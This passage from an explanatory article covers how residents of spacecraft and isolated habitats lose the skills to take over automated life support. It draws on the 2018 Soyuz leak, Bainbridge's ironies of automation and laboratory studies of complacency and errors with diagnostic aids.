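# Skill loss and manual takeover in isolated communities that depend on automated life support

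## What it takes to run life support by hand

Life support is the equipment that keeps air, pressure, temperature, water and power within limits that people can survive. Spacecraft, sealed habitats and polar stations depend on it, and automated controllers do much of the work. When a controller fails, residents have to do its job by hand. This is called a takeover, or "return to manual" in laboratory research. A takeover can go wrong because people have lost a skill through lack of practice (skill atrophy), never learned it, or don't have the parts, time or permission they need.

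By the early 1980s, psychologists were writing about skill loss and manual takeover in process plants and cockpits. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the problem because AI systems can diagnose faults and make decisions as well as handle routine control. Some writers now extend the worry to whole societies and call it gradual disempowerment.

### A two-millimetre hole

On the evening of 29 August 2018, ground controllers saw the air pressure in the International Space Station fall slightly. According to Spaceflight Now's *Cosmonauts plug small air leak on the International Space Station*, they judged that the crew was in no immediate danger and let them sleep. In the morning they told the crew to look for a leak. After extensive checks the crew found a hole two millimetres wide in a docked Russian Soyuz capsule, covered it with tape, and sent endoscope pictures to mission control near Moscow.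 American controllers, the station's commander and Russian engineers then argued about the best way to plug it. Russian managers chose a strip of cloth soaked in sealant, and two cosmonauts pushed it into the hole about 18 hours after the first drop in pressure. The crew listened for escaping air with a sensitive microphone, heard none, and topped up the station's air from tanks on a cargo ship. That day NASA's *International Space Station Status* (2018) reported that the pressure was holding steady.

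The 2018 Soyuz leak involved every step of a manual takeover: noticing a fault, diagnosing it, choosing a remedy and acting, while keeping the system stable. Zaccarine's *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations* (2024) gives almost the same sequence for spacecraft faults: detection, diagnosis, decision and response. Stabilising is treated separately here because it runs alongside the other steps and allows more time for them. In 2018 this was done with tape. At first the tape only slowed the leak, as NASASpaceflight's *Soyuz/Station atmosphere leak no threat to Crew* (2018) reported, but that gave the engineers enough time to argue.

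Different steps need different skills. Noticing a problem takes attention and a sense of what normal readings look like. Diagnosing it takes knowledge of how the system works and what state it is currently in. Choosing a remedy draws on the same knowledge, because a person has to predict what the remedy will do before trying it. Acting and stabilising take practised manual skill, such as turning a valve by the right amount at the right moment. In the still influential *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) mainly distinguishes between the manual skills used to stabilise a process and the cognitive skills used to find out what is wrong with it.

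Machines can do any of this work, and the degree of automation is how much of it they do. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used scheme with four kinds of task: presenting information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. These map closely onto the steps of a takeover, so people stop practising whichever steps are automated. If a controller only raises an alarm, residents still diagnose the fault each time, but if it also diagnoses, chooses and acts, they practise none of these steps.

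Station crews still use some hand methods by design. *Crew response to rapid station depressurization* (Thirsk, 2015), a former station astronaut's account, describes what a crew does first in a serious leak. They read the pressure from a handheld analogue gauge, work out in their heads how fast it is falling, and estimate the "reserve time" left until it reaches 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), about two-thirds of sea-level pressure. If the reserve time drops to ten minutes or less, they stop searching for the leak and take refuge in a part of the station they know to be sound or in a Soyuz with the hatch closed.

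### How long people have

The reserve time is one case of a time margin, the time between a failure and the point at which it causes serious harm. A community can recover a function if

recovery time < time margin,

where recovery time is the sum of the time spent noticing, diagnosing, choosing and acting, with the people, knowledge and parts that the community can actually reach. That ability is what recoverability means. Stabilising works on the other side of the inequality, by stretching the margin.

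*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, a NASA study by Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018), uses a closely related measure called time to criticality, which is counted from the first sign of a problem rather than from the failure itself. That sign can come long after the failure, and automation can lengthen the delay. An automatic controller that compensates for a slow fault holds the readings steady, so, as Bainbridge pointed out, the trend may not show until it is beyond control. By then much of the margin has gone, and nobody has started looking for the fault.

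For a sealed room the arithmetic is simple. Suppose four people live in 400 cubic metres of air at sea-level pressure and room temperature, and both the carbon dioxide remover and the oxygen supply stop. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), a technical brief for spacecraft designers, puts one crew member's output at 1.04 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day and oxygen use at 0.82 kilograms, on a day that includes exercise. The time to reach any level is then

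t = V × Δc × ρ ÷ (n × m),

with V the volume of air, Δc the change in the gas's share of that air, ρ the density of the gas, n the number of people and m the daily amount per person. Two per cent of 400 cubic metres is 8 cubic metres of carbon dioxide, which weighs about 14.5 kilograms. Four people breathe out 4.16 kilograms a day, so they get there in about three and a half days. A fall in oxygen from 21 to 16 per cent means the loss of 20 cubic metres, or about 26.4 kilograms, which takes them about eight days.

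| Failure | Level reached | Time for four people in 400 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon dioxide removal | 0.4% (3 mmHg), NASA's limit for a one-hour average | about 17 hours |
| No carbon dioxide removal | 0.6% (4.5 mmHg), above which crews have reported fatigue and nausea | about 1 day |
| No carbon dioxide removal | 2% (15 mmHg), roughly the peak on Apollo 13 | about 3.5 days |
| No oxygen supply | 16% oxygen | about 8 days |
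| Hole 2 mm across | 490 mmHg total pressure | 3 to 4 days |
| Hole 4 to 5 cm across | 490 mmHg total pressure | about 10 minutes |

Carbon dioxide would become a problem in this room before low oxygen did. Air with 16 per cent oxygen at sea-level pressure provides about as much oxygen as people breathe in Mexico City, whereas 2 per cent carbon dioxide is five times NASA's limit. The crew would start to feel unwell long before carbon dioxide reached that level, probably while they were still working on the repair. It is not settled whether they would also think less clearly. NASA cites several studies that found no loss of performance at the carbon dioxide levels usual in spacecraft and submarines, but those levels are well below 2 per cent.

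How quickly carbon dioxide builds up depends partly on the occupants. *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* (Ewert, Downs and Keener, 2021) revised NASA's older metabolic rates to allow for longer exercise and different bodies. At the revised rates, carbon dioxide would reach 2 per cent in nearly five days with four small people and in less than three with four large, very fit ones. At the older rates, cancelling exercise would add about half a day. Volume matters more than body size, fitness or exercise. In a capsule with a twentieth of the space, carbon dioxide would reach 2 per cent in about four hours.

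Air leaks into a vacuum at a rate proportional to the area of the hole, so a hole ten times as wide empties a room a hundred times as fast. This is why the last two rows of the table differ so much. The 2018 hole left days to respond, and longer on the station than in the imaginary room because the station holds more air, so there was ample time for an 18-hour recovery.

Badger and colleagues estimated time to criticality for the station's systems as they stood in 2018: seconds for fire, toxic air or a hull breach, minutes to hours for managing cabin pressure, and anything from minutes for a water leak to weeks for declining water quality. Human skill makes little difference in the fastest failures. Bainbridge argued that a failure that does its harm within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if nobody can provide that response at an acceptable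 risk. In the slowest failures, people may have time to read the manual or wait for help. Practised skill matters most when the margin is minutes to a few days.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge called this an irony because trying to remove the human makes the human's remaining work more crucial and more difficult.

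Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. Earlier studies had compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new setting. The experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new level in a few actions, while the inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore have become a beginner again. Diagnosis suffers too, because a rusty operator who sees a reading swing cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Operators face these problems when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual.

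Knowledge fades for a similar reason. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Even a knowledgeable operator needs time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In a leak with ten minutes of reserve time, this step would use up all of it.

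Laboratory work on vigilance has shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. People therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm is broken. Automation complacency, the habit of not checking a system enough when it has worked well so far, makes this harder.

Bainbridge's remark about generations matters most for an isolated community. In 1983, former manual operators were supervising the automated plants, using skills they had built up by running the process themselves. Their successors would not have that experience. A good safety record in a system's first years may therefore owe a lot to people trained before it existed, and is weak evidence of how safe the system will be after they leave. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely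 need manual intervention, may need the most spending on training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument with no measurements of how fast a skill fades. Its point about manual control rests on a comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators. It does not follow the same people through years of disuse, so the claim that an idle expert comes to resemble a novice is a plausible inference. Later work has continued the argument without establishing how fast skills fade. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to see where the ironies persist. Vu and colleagues reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and listed skill decay among the lasting effects of automation. They doubted how far the findings apply to office work because so many of the underlying studies involve physical control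 tasks in emergencies, but those tasks are similar to running life support by hand.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not apply. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that training, procedures and design can each enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

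Operators may resist losing their skill, too. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Designers can also reduce the skill needed. Badger and colleagues recommend simpler connections between systems and sturdier materials, so that faults take longer to become critical. In the sealed room, doubling the volume of air per person would double the time available to learn a forgotten procedure. Space and mass are expensive on a spacecraft, but in a settlement on the ground, extra room might well cost less than decades of drills.

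### Lost, never learned, or out of reach

A manual takeover can fail because residents have lost a skill or because they never learned it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that applies Bainbridge's argument to software agents, distinguishes the decline of skills that users once had from the case of users who never develop the foundations because they relied on an agent while they were still learning. Refresher training, meaning repeated practice to keep a learned skill usable, is suited only to people who once had the skill. Anyone who never learned it needs a teacher, and in a small community the last person able to teach it may have gone home or died. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of earlier performance, so if nobody tested the residents before the automation arrived, a clumsy takeover could be the result of either.

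People can also have every skill they need and still fail because they lack a part. On Apollo 13, in 1970, an oxygen tank exploded and three men had to live for four days in a lunar module supplied for two men for two days. Carbon dioxide rose to 14.9 mmHg. The lunar module had too few canisters of lithium hydroxide, the chemical that absorbed the gas. The command module had usable canisters, but they were a different shape. Ground staff worked out how to adapt them with plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose. NASA recounts that after the crew built the adapter, the level fell to 1 mmHg. The astronauts had the manual skill to build it, but they also needed a design and materials that happened to be on board.

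Residents may also lack permission to act. A resident may know exactly which valve to close but find that the software accepts the command only from a remote control centre. Badger and colleagues had to make it a key assumption of their Mars scenario that the crew would have every command and reading available to controllers on Earth. Operators who know a plant only through computer screens may also be unable to tell what it is doing when the screens fail, so Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the main readings directly to their instruments.

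An investigator can start by supplying the missing tool, part or password. If people then succeed, more training would not have helped them.

### What isolation takes away

The 2018 crew had help. Controllers on the ground noticed the leak, engineers near Moscow studied the pictures, a cargo ship had brought the spare air, and two Soyuz capsules were available for evacuation. Isolation removes these supports, and each loss affects a different part of the inequality. Without outside experts, diagnosis and choice take longer. Without new people, nobody can replace a specialist who is injured or leaves. Without resupply, a repair that needs a missing part may never be finished. Evacuation is the fallback whenever recovery takes too long, so losing it turns a failed repair into a disaster.

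The station still has that fallback and recently used part of it. In June 2026, five of the people on board sheltered in a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule while cosmonauts tried to fix a persistent leak on the Russian side (Wall, *Astronauts on International Space Station take shelter in SpaceX Dragon*, 2026). The order to prepare for evacuation came amid a disagreement between NASA and Russia over how to repair the cracks (South China Morning Post, *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station*, 2026). The crew soon returned to normal operations (Billings, *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*, 2026). Plenty of expertise was available, but having more advisers can slow the choice of a remedy as well as improve it.

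A crew at Mars would have neither the advisers nor the capsule home. When the Sun lies between Mars and Earth, little or no communication gets through for two to three weeks. If carbon dioxide removal failed at the start of that period, four people in the 400-cubic-metre room would raise the level past 2 per cent within a few days. Zaccarine cites planning figures of roughly 900 to 1,200 days for such missions, the longer of them without resupply. Each canister of lithium hydroxide, the station's current backup, works only once, so even this simple and dependable hand method lasts only as long as the stock.

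Polar stations in winter are less completely cut off. Aircraft and ships may be unable to reach them for months, but crews can get advice by satellite and breathe the air outside. The cold determines how long they have to respond to a failure, and power and heating matter most.

### How much the machines do today

On the International Space Station, automation handles the fast reactions and people do most of the thinking. *International Space Station (ISS) Responses to Rapid Depressurization* (Curry and Prokhorov, 2002) describes how software detects and responds to a rapid loss of pressure, while the crew hunts for the hole if time allows. The American carbon dioxide remover passes cabin air through one bed of absorbent crystals while it heats another and vents the trapped gas to space, then switches its valves so that the beds swap roles. About 350,000 sensors monitor the station and its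 crew.

Readings from the station's life support go to the ground, where nearly all the analysis happens. Badger and colleagues estimated that people sent a command to the air-conditioning and pressure systems, or confirmed an automatic action, every few minutes, and did so for the water system every few hours. Unplanned interventions happened every few days or weeks. Life support maintenance is also manual, and an analysis that Zaccarine cites found that it took the crew longer than their schedule allowed. Skill loss caused by automation is therefore only part of the station's problem, because much of the skill a crew would need on its own belongs to controllers on the ground.

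Polar stations vary, but they commonly run their generators and heating plant under automatic control and keep mechanics and electricians on site through the winter, so people with practical knowledge of the machinery are there.

Designers of deep-space habitats want to bring the analysis on board. Badger and colleagues call for a "vehicle system manager", software that would assess the whole craft, respond to faults, plan and issue commands. Two NASA-backed research programmes have worked on what they call smart habitats. Zaccarine's work belongs to one of them. *HabSim-HMS*, by Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues in the other, describes a simulator of a lunar habitat in which software reads distributed sensors, traces each symptom to its likely cause through a table of dependencies, and schedules repair agents to fix the fault. A crew display shows the predicted results of different decisions.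 Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that onboard computers are limited and that adding automatic controls to a complex system can raise the risk of accidents. Because the simulated habitat has no residents, researchers can use it to test fault-finding software, but not to learn how well a crew would manage by hand after years of living with that software.

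## Laboratory crews with simulated life support and a diagnostic aid

For several decades psychologists have studied manual takeover by having volunteers run a simulated system with a computer's help, then making the computer fail. The experiments are small and usually last hours, but they allow comparisons that would be hard to make in an occupied habitat, because experimenters can test people before they get the automation, break it on purpose, and keep a comparison group that never had it.

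### Faults that the monitor missed

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can take over. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice failures by having 40 volunteers run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic monitor watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the monitor missed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with a constant monitor were much worse at catching its misses than those whose monitor varied.

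*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described more fully what was probably the first of the two experiments in that study. Twenty-four adults supervised four temperature and pressure gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions made a pointer drift off centre. When the computer caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer reset the gauge in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. For some volunteers the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, for others it caught nine, and for the rest it alternated between those two rates. The experimenters told all the volunteers that the computer was imperfect.

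In the first block, detection rates did not differ significantly between volunteers with constant and alternating monitors. After the fourth block, volunteers with an alternating monitor were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with a constant monitor stayed low. That rate was not significantly different whether the constant monitor caught 14 malfunctions and missed an eighth of them, or caught nine and missed almost half, so people became about as complacent with the less reliable device. Everyone had done well when watching the gauges unaided, which rules out a difference in ability.

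For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the monitor off. People used to a monitor of constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the others did. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been at least 99 per cent reliable, though they had tested none above 87.5 per cent.

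Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people whose only task was watching the gauges caught the monitor's misses very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the monitor was. This sort of automation complacency seems to depend on having other tasks, which residents of a habitat nearly always have.

In another experiment from 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues looked for a loss of manual skill after periods of automation and found no lasting drop in performance. Twenty-four young adults did the same three tasks in ten-minute turns. Most of them worked by hand, then with one task automated, then by hand again, and went through this cycle four times. Six had no automation and served as a comparison. The result fits Bainbridge's advice that operators should take the controls for a short period in each shift, although ten minutes without using a joystick is very mild disuse. Parasuraman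 and colleagues left open whether longer periods of automation would do harm.

### One fault in AutoCAMS

The gauges in those experiments were not connected to a working system, so a volunteer who spotted a drift only had to press a key. A simulator called AutoCAMS is much closer to life support. It descends from the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), which Sauer, Hockey and Wastell used in research for the European Space Agency (*Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, 2000). Automatic controllers keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range. These five quantities affect one another, so an operator who corrects one without understanding the rest can create a new disturbance.

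Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a revised version, AutoCAMS 2.0, in which an automated aid can help with faults. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) explains what an operator has to do without the aid.

Suppose a valve in the oxygen supply becomes blocked. A master alarm lights up and a clock starts, but the operator still has to find the cause. The oxygen and nitrogen lines have nine possible faults, including blocks, leaks, valves stuck open and defective sensors. The tank levels, flow meters and history graphs are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. Low oxygen flow would suggest a block, but other faults can look similar, so the operator needs further readings to rule them out. Two to four readings are enough to identify most faults. For the hardest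 ones, the operator also has to intervene in the system and watch how it responds.

The operator then picks a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to keep oxygen in range by hand. If the repair was the right one, the light turns green and the automatic controllers resume. If it was wrong, the light stays red and the operator must continue by hand until a correct repair is complete. The operator also has two side tasks, entering the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute.

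The alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but the operator has to do the rest of the takeover. The software logs every click, so the experimenters can see which step operators do worse without the automation.

CAMS greatly accelerates the simulated processes to fit a short test, so events move faster than they would in a real cabin. Sauer and colleagues counted carbon dioxide above 1.5 per cent as an error, a level that four people in the 400-cubic-metre room described earlier would take about two and a half days to reach. Results from these simulators therefore apply best to failures that leave a crew only minutes to respond.

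### Fifty-six students and three kinds of aid

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to run AutoCAMS in a session of four and a half hours, and all of them passed a test on fault procedures. On the second day the experimenters divided them at random into four groups of 14. An unaided group worked without help throughout. Everyone else had an aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm, and the groups differed in what else it did:

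- In the diagnosis-only group, it did nothing more.
- In the advice group, it also listed the actions needed, and the students carried them out.
- In the full-automation group, it carried out the actions itself once the student had approved the diagnosis.

The experimenters warned the students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

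Five 40-minute blocks followed, each with six matched faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The aids were available for the next three blocks and removed for the last. The fourth block contained an extra fault, for which the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis.

| | Unaided | Diagnosis only | Advice | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnoses, block 1 | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
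| Correct first diagnoses, blocks 2 to 4 | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Average time to the correct repair order, blocks 2 to 4 | slower than with an aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range during faults, blocks 2 to 4 | longer than with an aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who got the extra fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
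| Manual control of oxygen, block 5 compared with block 1 | better | better | better | slightly worse |

While the aids worked, students made almost no diagnostic errors, found faults faster and reported less workload. Students with full automation also remembered more of their carbon dioxide entries straight away. They ordered the right repair more than seven seconds sooner than the other aided students, although their screens showed the same diagnosis. They seem to have accepted it more quickly.

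In the fifth block, without the aid, students diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Two hours of receiving diagnoses from the aid had not weakened their ability to make their own. The diagnosis-only and advice groups, which had controlled oxygen manually during every repair, were considerably better at it than in the first block. The full-automation group, which had not done it for two hours, was slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence for this difference weak. They tested it by comparing the full-automation group with the other two aided groups combined, and they had lost four students' data to technical problems.

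The full-automation group's result may reflect a lack of practice more than a loss of skill. The students had learned manual control only the day before, and the other groups were still improving. The result is most relevant to newcomers who learn their job on a system that already carries out the actions for them.

The students probably kept their diagnostic skill because they continued to practise it, even though the aid had automated that step as well. They opened about 93 per cent of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. Over time they checked more efficiently, dropping readings that were merely useful and keeping the essential ones. On the hardest faults, however, the full-automation group often skipped the interventions needed to tell two possible causes apart. After years of correct diagnoses, people might trust the aid enough to stop checking, and they would then lose this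 practice too.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

The aid's wrong diagnosis in the fourth block caused more trouble than its removal. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 ordered the repair it proposed. This is a commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong automated recommendation. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three aided groups did not differ significantly, so a lower degree of automation offered no protection here. The mistake wastes at least a minute in AutoCAMS, and in a habitat it could also use up a spare part.

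Of the 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis, and these readings plainly contradicted the aid. The other seven had skipped at least one necessary reading. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, and the experimenters suspected that they had looked at the readings without taking them in.

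They tested this with another 88 engineering students, all of whom had full automation. This time the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student had to report what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three of the four said that nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

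The numbers are small, but they are evidence against relying on a common safeguard, which is to require a person to check and approve an automated decision before it takes effect. Even if a log confirms that the person opened every gauge, they may not have taken in any of the readings.

Seeing the aid fail early helped students avoid commission errors later. Half of the 88 students saw it get a diagnosis wrong at the start of the session. Two of those 44 made a commission error at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times beforehand. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others. They continued to check this thoroughly even as their trust in the aid, which had dropped sharply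 after the failure, slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that trainers could use this. A crew's refresher training might include some deliberately wrong diagnoses from the aid, which would be easy to arrange on a simulator. These exercises would matter more with a more reliable aid, because residents would rarely see it fail in normal use.

Training is unlikely to solve the problem, however. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent such errors, that both experts and beginners make them, and that they can affect teams as well as individuals. The experiment with 88 students qualifies that conclusion but does not overturn it, because two students made the error even after they had seen the aid fail.

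The rate of commission errors also varies widely, from 21 to 75 per cent in earlier experiments by the Berlin laboratory. Professional pilots make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots in a simulator had an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. When the aid was right, pilots made more correct decisions than they did without it. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even when it conflicted with how the aircraft felt. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing.

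### Does more automation make takeover harder?

Manzey and colleagues conclude that an aid that diagnoses and advises, but leaves the actions to people, is a reasonable compromise. Such an aid would suit a habitat whose residents need to keep their manual skills. However, an earlier experiment on essentially the same task suggests the opposite.

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared three forms of support. At the low degree of automation, operators had a computerised guide to fault-finding. At the middle degree, the software diagnosed the fault and advised on the remedy. At the high degree, it also carried out the remedy, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The support failed completely in a tenth of the trials, and operators at the middle degree then lost more time identifying faults than those at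 the high degree. Lorenz and colleagues had not expected this, and their explanation was that people who did not have to carry out the remedy had used the time to study the fault.

Manzey and colleagues thought that the comparison was hard to interpret because practice effects were strong and the most automated version always allowed a fixed interval for a veto, which put its users under different time pressure from everyone else. In the 2002 experiment the slowdown was in diagnosis, while in the 2012 experiment diagnosis was unharmed and the loss was in manual control. Both results are compatible with the idea that people keep the skills they go on using. Full automation left people free to keep diagnosing in the earlier experiment, but deprived them of practice at controlling the oxygen in the later one. If that is right, the degree of automation may matter less than what people do with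 the time it saves.

A crew may have to take over in the middle of the night, when they are tired. The Berlin laboratory tested 32 engineering students on AutoCAMS, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the diagnosis-only aid and half had full automation. Tired students were more careful. They took longer to check each diagnosis, and only one of the 16 who met the aid's first error at night followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who met it by day. This extra care took more effort and slowed their responses on a side task. Students with full automation found faults as quickly at night as by day, but they were slower at night once the automation was gone. The diagnosis-only group did not slow down in this way, although the statistical evidence for this difference between the groups was borderline.

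With single experiments pointing in different directions, it makes sense to pool them. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, including the one with 56 students, that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They had measured performance in too many different ways for the analysts to average the results directly. Instead, the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. In its simplest form with tied results it is

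τ = (C − D) ÷ √(P × (P − T)),

where P is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, D the number in which it went with worse performance, and T the number in which performance did not differ. A value of 1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it declined with every step.

More automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when people took over after it broke down. The average association was 0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 after a breakdown, across nine. The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed a situation with automation that also selected an action. Their averages were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown.

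These figures are less certain than they look. In the experiment with 56 students, the three aided groups can be compared in three pairs. The full-automation group did worse after the takeover than each of the other two, which did not differ from each other, so τ = −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82. The experimenters had called this effect weak, but the correlation is close to the maximum because ranks ignore the size of a difference. The analysts acknowledged that their coding was coarse. The evidence for the −0.90 is also narrow. Only two of the six experiments used to calculate it clearly measured takeover after a breakdown, and both were AutoCAMS studies from Berlin.

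In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that models based on degrees of automation have predicted very little in the realistic simulators of complex plants where they study operators. They note that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They consider these four alongside their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, routine performance was worse in one of the five studies, better in another, and no different in the other three. The nuclear operators also understood the situation better with more automation, whereas the meta-analysis had found the opposite tendency. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the models' predictions may be useful for simple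 work, but doubt that anyone should rely on them when designing a safety-critical plant.

Their case against a general rule is persuasive, but it offers less evidence about manual takeover. Only one of the five studies, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual control. It found no effect, but a single null result leaves the question open.

It is also unclear whether a settlement's residents would be more like licensed nuclear operators, who have long training and do the job full time, or the engineering students. Someone who takes a short course and then looks after a small community's air supply alongside other work may have more in common with the students.

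### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and in a mock habitat

Researchers at Texas A&M University developed Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant that helps crews handle life-support faults when they cannot count on mission control. It has been tested with both students and professionals. Selva et al. (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, describe a four-year, NASA-funded project on how such assistants affect a crew's performance, workload and situational awareness. The software reads live data on oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants. When a value leaves its normal range, it alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and displays a procedure for fixing the problem. The crew still decide and act, so it automates about as much as the advice aid in Berlin.

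*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT* (Josan et al., 2022) describes a test in which each participant had one session with Daphne-AT and one without, with five faults to resolve in each. The faults included a failure of the carbon dioxide remover. Participants worked in a virtual model of the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a mock habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and followed the same procedures as crews in the real one. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the participants were graduate students with varying knowledge of aerospace engineering. With the assistant, they resolved more faults in less time and with less mental workload, but their awareness of the situation did not change significantly.

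The researchers then tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself, which hosts analogue missions, where people live in a mock spacecraft or a remote station so that researchers can study how real crews would fare. Eight crews of four, including NASA engineers and pilots, lived there for 45 days each. The assistant made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, attributed part of the contrast with the students to training and experience. The professionals had also spent more time with the assistant and had more chances to work through different faults, and the researchers can present only a limited number of faults.

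Selva's explanation is plausible, because an assistant that finds the right procedure helps most when people do not yet know where to look. After several weeks of practice on a limited set of faults, a crew may need that help less. The assistant might have helped again if the crews had faced a new fault. With only eight crews, the researchers could also have missed a modest improvement.

A null result is mildly good news for recoverability. If trained crews are about as fast without an assistant as with it, they should lose little time when it breaks down. The students gained more from Daphne-AT, so they would presumably have lost more if it had failed. A community that used such an assistant instead of training would be in the students' position.

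Neither trial establishes whether long use of Daphne-AT reduces a crew's own skill. The reported results compare performance with and without the assistant. To detect skill loss, researchers would need to test each crew unaided at the start and end of its stay, and compare the change with that in crews who never had the assistant. Even then, practice over 45 days might hide any decline.

### What two hours cannot show about years

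Manzey and colleagues note that complacency and difficulties with takeover develop over months and years in real workplaces, whereas they had to produce them within hours in their experiments. They thought the weak effect they found on manual control might underestimate the effect in practice, but they could not tell by how much.

Such a study tests volunteers while their training is still fresh, so the result provides almost no evidence of how fast a skill fades. The volunteers have also just been warned to check the aid, and would probably be more careful than residents who had watched it work correctly for six years. An experiment with one set of volunteers also cannot reproduce the change of generations that worried Bainbridge.

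Sauer and colleagues trained 25 students and staff at the University of Hull on CAMS for about six hours. Some learned to follow set procedures. Others learned how the parts of the system affect one another, and their instructor repeatedly asked them to predict what a fault would do. The trainees then took an hour-long test. Eight months later, 17 of them returned to take the test again, without having practised in between.

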